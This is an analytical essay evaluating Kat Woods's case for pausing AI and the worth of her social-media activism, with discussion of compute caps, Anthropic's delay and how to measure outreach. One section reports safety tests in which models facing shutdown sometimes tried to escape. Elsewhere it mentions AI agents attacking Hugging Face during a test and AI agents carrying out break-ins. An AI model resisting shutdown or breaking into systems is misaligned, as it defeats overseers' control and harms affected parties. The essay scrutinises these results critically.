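A cap like this would weaken over time, because better algorithms get more out of the same computing power. If they doubled its effect every year, then after three years a developer under the cap could match a model that would have needed eight times as much computing power at the start. If the world's stock of chips also doubled each year, lifting the cap would allow another eightfold jump at once, for a total increase of 64 times. *We're not ready* warns that a temporary ban on large training runs that doesn't restrict algorithms or hardware could end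 in extraordinarily fast progress and a more intense race.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) try to close the gap by limiting research as well. Companies would disclose how they use their computing power, auditors would check, and no more than 15% could go to making AI more capable. They roughly estimate that this would delay an explosion in AI abilities by a year, which they think is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover.

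Checking all this across countries is harder. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* wrote that the world lacks the tools to slow the whole frontier deliberately, and asked the US government to help develop them. Constantin (2026), in *DealBook AGI panel*, reported the neurotechnology entrepreneur Max Hodak's objection that a ban on training would require "an exhaustive surveillance state". That seems exaggerated for giant data centres, which are hard to hide because they need a lot of power and special chips. It is more plausible for research on algorithms, which a small team can hide.

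### Proof of safety

Woods wants AI developers to prove that a product is safe before they sell it, as drug companies do. But unlike a drug in a laboratory, an AI system can harm the public before it is sold. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test. Developers would therefore need to pass some checks before training a model or using it internally.

The standard of proof matters too. Regulators approve drugs when trials suggest that the benefits outweigh the risks, but no trial can measure the risk of human extinction. Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, an opinion piece, argues that superintelligence cannot be controlled. If that is right, Woods's temporary pause would never end. A statement covered in The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* sets a somewhat clearer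 condition by calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that it is safe.

### Anthropic's six weeks

In November 2026 Anthropic delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. This counts in Woods's favour, since a leading company gave up time in a close race when no law or accident forced it to.

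But the delay will achieve little by itself. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) gave an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay would postpone dangerous abilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the group's forecasting model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, since researchers could keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

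These figures depend on one group's model, but the reasoning behind them is sound. They count against Woods's remark that "practically" any regulation would slow AI down, if she means by enough to matter. They also support her preference for a real pause over small delays. Lifland wants a real pause too, followed by hard bargaining with China. If the bargaining failed, he would favor resuming development as slowly as possible without losing to China.

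### The case against a pause

Amodei believes that AI can be built safely and would rather slow its development than stop it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that its benefits are very great (Amodei, 2026). His company would lose money in a pause, but that doesn't make him wrong. Other opponents add that safety researchers learn most from the newest models, and that a ban would push work underground or into countries with looser rules. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) fears that investors would leave and that the world might never build superintelligence, an outcome he considers worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

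Some of these points are weaker than they look. Researchers still don't understand the models they have, so they would have plenty to study during a pause. KatjaGrace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks it very unlikely that people would forget about something so valuable, and compares the worry to refusing to put out a burning person in case they can't get warm again.

A pause would forgo large benefits, but a small reduction in the risk of extinction would outweigh that loss. About 60 million of the world's roughly 8 billion people die each year. Even if AI would prevent every death from the day it arrived, a year's delay would mean the deaths of 0.75% of the people now alive. The delay would be worth it if it cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points.

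The strongest objection is that a badly designed pause might not reduce the risk at all. If only the more careful countries stopped, or if chips and algorithms accumulated during the pause, the race could end up faster and led by less careful countries. Woods's case therefore depends on a pause that is international, covers research as well as training, and lets each side check that the other is complying. She asks for an international pause but says little about research or verification, and none of the LessWrong posts listed on her author page, KatWoods, up to September 2025 discusses either.

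## Does Woods's high-volume social media posting help?

Nobody has measured how Woods's posts affect the people who see them. They probably help a little, because they take almost no effort to make and a few readers may go on to call a politician or join a campaign. They may also put some people off, and posts that overstate the evidence are the most likely to do harm.

### What Woods posts

Woods posts about AI on Reddit, a site divided into topic forums called subreddits, and has an account on Twitter (now X). Her posts include memes, short rebuttals of common objections, and news items that ask readers to act. On 20 December 2024, for example, she told LessWrong readers they could apply to test OpenAI's new model o3, which OpenAI was at first giving only to outside safety testers. The post is a good one of its kind because it is short and useful to anyone qualified to apply. It got 16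 karma and one comment.

Her LessWrong author page, KatWoods, lists no other post between December 2023 and June 2025, so most of her posts are elsewhere. It is unclear how often she posts or how many people follow her.

### Saying it out loud

In the 2024 interview on Clearer Thinking, Woods compared public opinion on AI to the story of the emperor's new clothes. She said most people already want AI companies to slow down and be careful, but go along with the race because hardly anyone objects loudly. In her view, people who speak up on social media, or like and share other people's posts, show politicians and companies how many people want this. She therefore thinks "slacktivism", usually an insult for activism that takes no effort, is "incredibly helpful" here.

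If she is right, a post can work without changing anyone's mind. It only has to make existing opinion visible.

Woods was probably right that most people want caution on AI, though she couldn't remember the exact figures. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* cites a 2026 NBC News poll in which American voters viewed AI more negatively, on balance, than ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. But it also cites a 2025 Seismic poll in which existential risk, Woods's main concern, came last among people's worries about AI in every demographic group, far below jobs, cyberattacks and surveillance.

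The case that posts influence politicians is weaker. Politicians can already learn from polls that voters dislike AI. They know less about which voters care enough to act, and they can learn almost nothing about that from a like, which takes no effort, but more from a phone call.

Woods did ask listeners for more than likes. She suggested that they:

- write to or call their representatives about particular bills, which she said could take three minutes and mattered because few people do it;
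- volunteer with PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause, whose website listed about 75 projects in need of writers, programmers, legal advisers and others;
- donate to PauseAI, to technical safety research, or to projects on the Nonlinear Network, which she runs;
- put a pause emoji in their profile names.

Woods's posting would do the most good if it led people who react with an emoji to make a phone call. Few people have protested in the street. A march on Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, according to Transformer.

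### "Everywhere I Look, I See Kat Woods"

The LessWrong user just_browsing wrote a post with this title to complain about Woods's content, tone and conduct on Reddit. The user said that she posted too much, that her memes weren't funny, that her titles were clickbait, and that her posts felt like "engagement bait" that pushed feelings instead of facts. In a follow-up comment, just_browsing partly blamed "power users such as Kat Woods" for making several subreddits feel increasingly alike.

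The complaint was mostly about presentation. The critic usually agreed with the facts behind the memes, considered AI safety a pressing issue, and would have praised the posts if they had been funny.

The post compared them to the campaigns of PETA, an animal rights group known for provocative publicity. Essays by Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, and videos of male chicks being ground up had persuaded just_browsing to go vegan, but PETA hadn't. just_browsing worried that PETA might have turned the public against veganism, and that sufficiently bad memes could likewise stop people from taking AI safety seriously.

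Another user, seed, found the memes funny and thought just_browsing was applying LessWrong's rules to the rest of the world. Seed argued that LessWrong users try to explain rather than persuade because the site exists to help people think better, but that AI safety aims to stop companies from deploying dangerous AI, and persuasion is a normal way to pursue a goal elsewhere. Seed saw nothing wrong with appealing to feelings as long as the facts are right, and said many of the posts simply answered bad arguments.

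Woods had explained in the 2024 interview why she wanted to reach people's feelings. When she worked on global poverty, she could show people a picture of a hungry child. AI risk is too abstract to trigger the same instincts, and she thinks this is partly why people don't take it seriously enough.

To show that PETA's approach works, seed copied a long list of victories from the group's website, including better welfare rules at McDonald's, an end to animal acts at the Ringling Bros. circus, and fashion brands giving up fur. But PETA credits the McDonald's decision to two years of negotiations and more than 400 demonstrations, and the circus's decision to 36 years of protests. Other victories came from lawsuits and undercover investigations. The list is decent evidence that persistent campaigning can move companies, but it provides very little evidence about memes. PETA also had no reason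 to count the people it had put off.

Seed also pointed out that just_browsing offered personal feelings and no data. That was fair, and just_browsing admitted that the post was partly "venting for the fun of it". Another commenter called the post bullying because it put Woods's name in the headline and mocked her style as "cringe". Someone else thought the tone was needlessly harsh but saw too little evidence of a personal attack.

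Supporters could reply that many of Woods's posts score well on Reddit, but the critic argued that people who dislike this sort of content leave, so the votes increasingly come from those who enjoy it. Suppose 600 readers of a subreddit like a kind of meme, 400 dislike it, and everyone votes. The meme scores 200. If 300 of the people who dislike it then leave, the next one scores 500, even though the audience is smaller and nobody has changed their mind. A high score therefore shows little more than that the remaining readers enjoy the posts.

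The argument about humour is largely a matter of taste, and a LessWrong regular is a poor judge of what works on everyone else. But just_browsing's more serious complaint was that one meme seemed to imply that all objections to AI risk are easy to debunk and that only a stupid person would still doubt it. Many thoughtful people have studied the question for years and remain very uncertain. Hiding that uncertainty may win over some readers, but it will lose those who later look into the question.

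### Did the model try to escape?

A LessWrong exchange about a safety test shows how people can exaggerate a true result when they repeat it. The testers gave an AI model a goal and then let it discover that it would soon be shut down. In some runs, the model tried to escape. In comments on her LessWrong profile, Woods asked how this didn't show that the model would escape if it could.

Woods said that one model tried to escape about 5% of the time when testers told it to pursue its goal "at all costs", and that Google's Gemini tried 1% of the time without that instruction. She argued that 1% is a lot when people run a model millions of times a day. She also thought the situation was realistic, since an AI assistant that reads someone's email could easily learn that its user plans to replace it.

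The 1% applies only to runs set up like the test. If people used a model ten million times a day and it tried to escape in 1% of all uses, there would be 100,000 attempts a day. But most people are asking for things like a recipe or help with a spreadsheet. If one use in 10,000 gives the model a goal, news of its own shutdown and an apparent way out, there would be 1,000 such uses and about ten attempts a day, which is 10,000 times fewer but still worth worrying about.

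A rate this low is also hard to measure. If it came from one attempt in a hundred runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.03% to 5%. And a real company's security might stop an attempted escape.

So the results support the narrower claim that some models occasionally try to avoid being shut down when a test gives them the motive and the opportunity. Woods was right that rare behaviour matters in a product used on this scale, and that users give their AI agents reckless instructions. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 have made that worry look better founded. But someone who sees only a headline that an AI "tried to escape" will probably think this happens much more often, and in less artificial conditions, than it did in the tests.

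### Caution and status

In 2021 Woods promised to heed experienced people's doubts, but she later became more suspicious of the motives behind them. In a LessWrong comment after FTX collapsed, she argued that people in AI safety and EA who care about status are more likely to worry about downside risks, because the community rewards that worry with respect and funding. She wrote that many try to avoid things going wrong "in a way that could look bad for them". She attributed this partly to the "Copenhagen" theory of ethics, the idea that people blame anyone who gets involved in a problem, even someone who makes it better.

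In an older LessWrong question, just_browsing described the opposite incentive. An activist who says something controversial gets attention, which can help their career and fundraising, but the bad impression harms the whole movement. The critic also accepted that a movement with no extreme voices might never make progress.

Both accounts are plausible, because caution impresses EA funders while provocation attracts followers. Someone who posts constantly on Reddit is more tempted to provoke. Either way, a person can raise a concern for selfish reasons and still be right. Woods's 2021 standard was better here because it meant considering how much the doubters knew, whatever their motives.

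Transformer reports that the commentator Anton Leicht, one of the doubters, fears a badly run popular movement could ruin what he considers AI safety's two main assets. These are the credibility of its experts and vague but broad public support for regulation.

Alarming messages about AI also risk encouraging violence. In April 2026 police arrested a 20-year-old man after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The suspect had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack and all other violence. Transformer argues that political organising gives angry people something better to do, and that decades of dire climate warnings led to less violence than one might expect if such messages reliably radicalised people. This counts in favour of Woods's habit of ending posts by suggesting phone calls and petitions,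 since a frightening message that suggests no peaceful action is probably more dangerous.

### Measuring outreach

Woods is now one of many people trying to reach the public. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a drive to sponsor social media posts and work with influencers such as the YouTube star Hank Green, along with an eight-week fellowship for experienced creators. The trailer for *The AI Doc*, a documentary about the threat from superhuman AI, had 5.8 million views on YouTube. With so much professional material available, another meme probably adds less than it did in 2024.

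The most detailed attempt to compare such work covers video. Abramovitch and Austin (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, collected view counts and video lengths from YouTube and estimated each channel's costs. They then scored the channels by quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar:

views × video length × share watched × audience quality × fidelity × alignment of message, divided by cost

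The first three terms give the minutes people spent watching. The next three are ratings of who was watching, how accurately the video conveyed its message, and how well that message fitted the aims of AI safety. These ratings are largely judgement calls. Robert Miles, who makes explanatory videos about AI safety, got a high rating partly because Abramovitch had asked about 50 people for their favourite creators.

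Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators*, a recruitment page, gives a figure of about 120 viewer-minutes per dollar. If 100,000 people look at a meme for five seconds each, the total is about 8,300 minutes, or as much viewing time as $70 would buy in video at that rate. This is decent value if the meme took an hour to make. But twelve people who glance at a picture for five seconds each learn much less than one person who follows an argument for a minute, so memes ought to get far lower quality ratings.

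Even for video, nobody knows how much a minute of viewing is worth. One team of video makers guessed that an hour of viewing was worth between 1/300 and 1/3 as much as an hour spent reading its website. Commenters on the YouTube study objected that it measured how much people watched, not what they did afterwards. Another creator decided against making short videos, believing that their makers rarely get viewers to join a chat server, let alone a protest. If that is right, people who post memes probably manage it even less often.

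Surveys can get closer to what people believe. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026, asking people before and after the event how large they thought the risk was, how confident they were, and how much priority the world should give it. But these people had chosen to spend an evening on the subject, so any change in their views would be a poor guide to how a meme affects someone scrolling past.

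A randomised experiment could test the memes directly by showing them to some people and unrelated jokes to others, then asking both groups about AI a week later. It would need to be large, because one meme is unlikely to shift opinion by much. If about half of people already support a pause, detecting a shift of one percentage point would take roughly 39,000 people in each group. With 1,000 in each, the researchers could reliably detect only a shift of about six points or more.

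With less effort, Woods could get some evidence of whether her posts lead people to act. She could give each post its own link to PauseAI's volunteer page or a list of representatives' phone numbers, count how many people sign up or report making a call, and drop the kinds of post that lead to neither.
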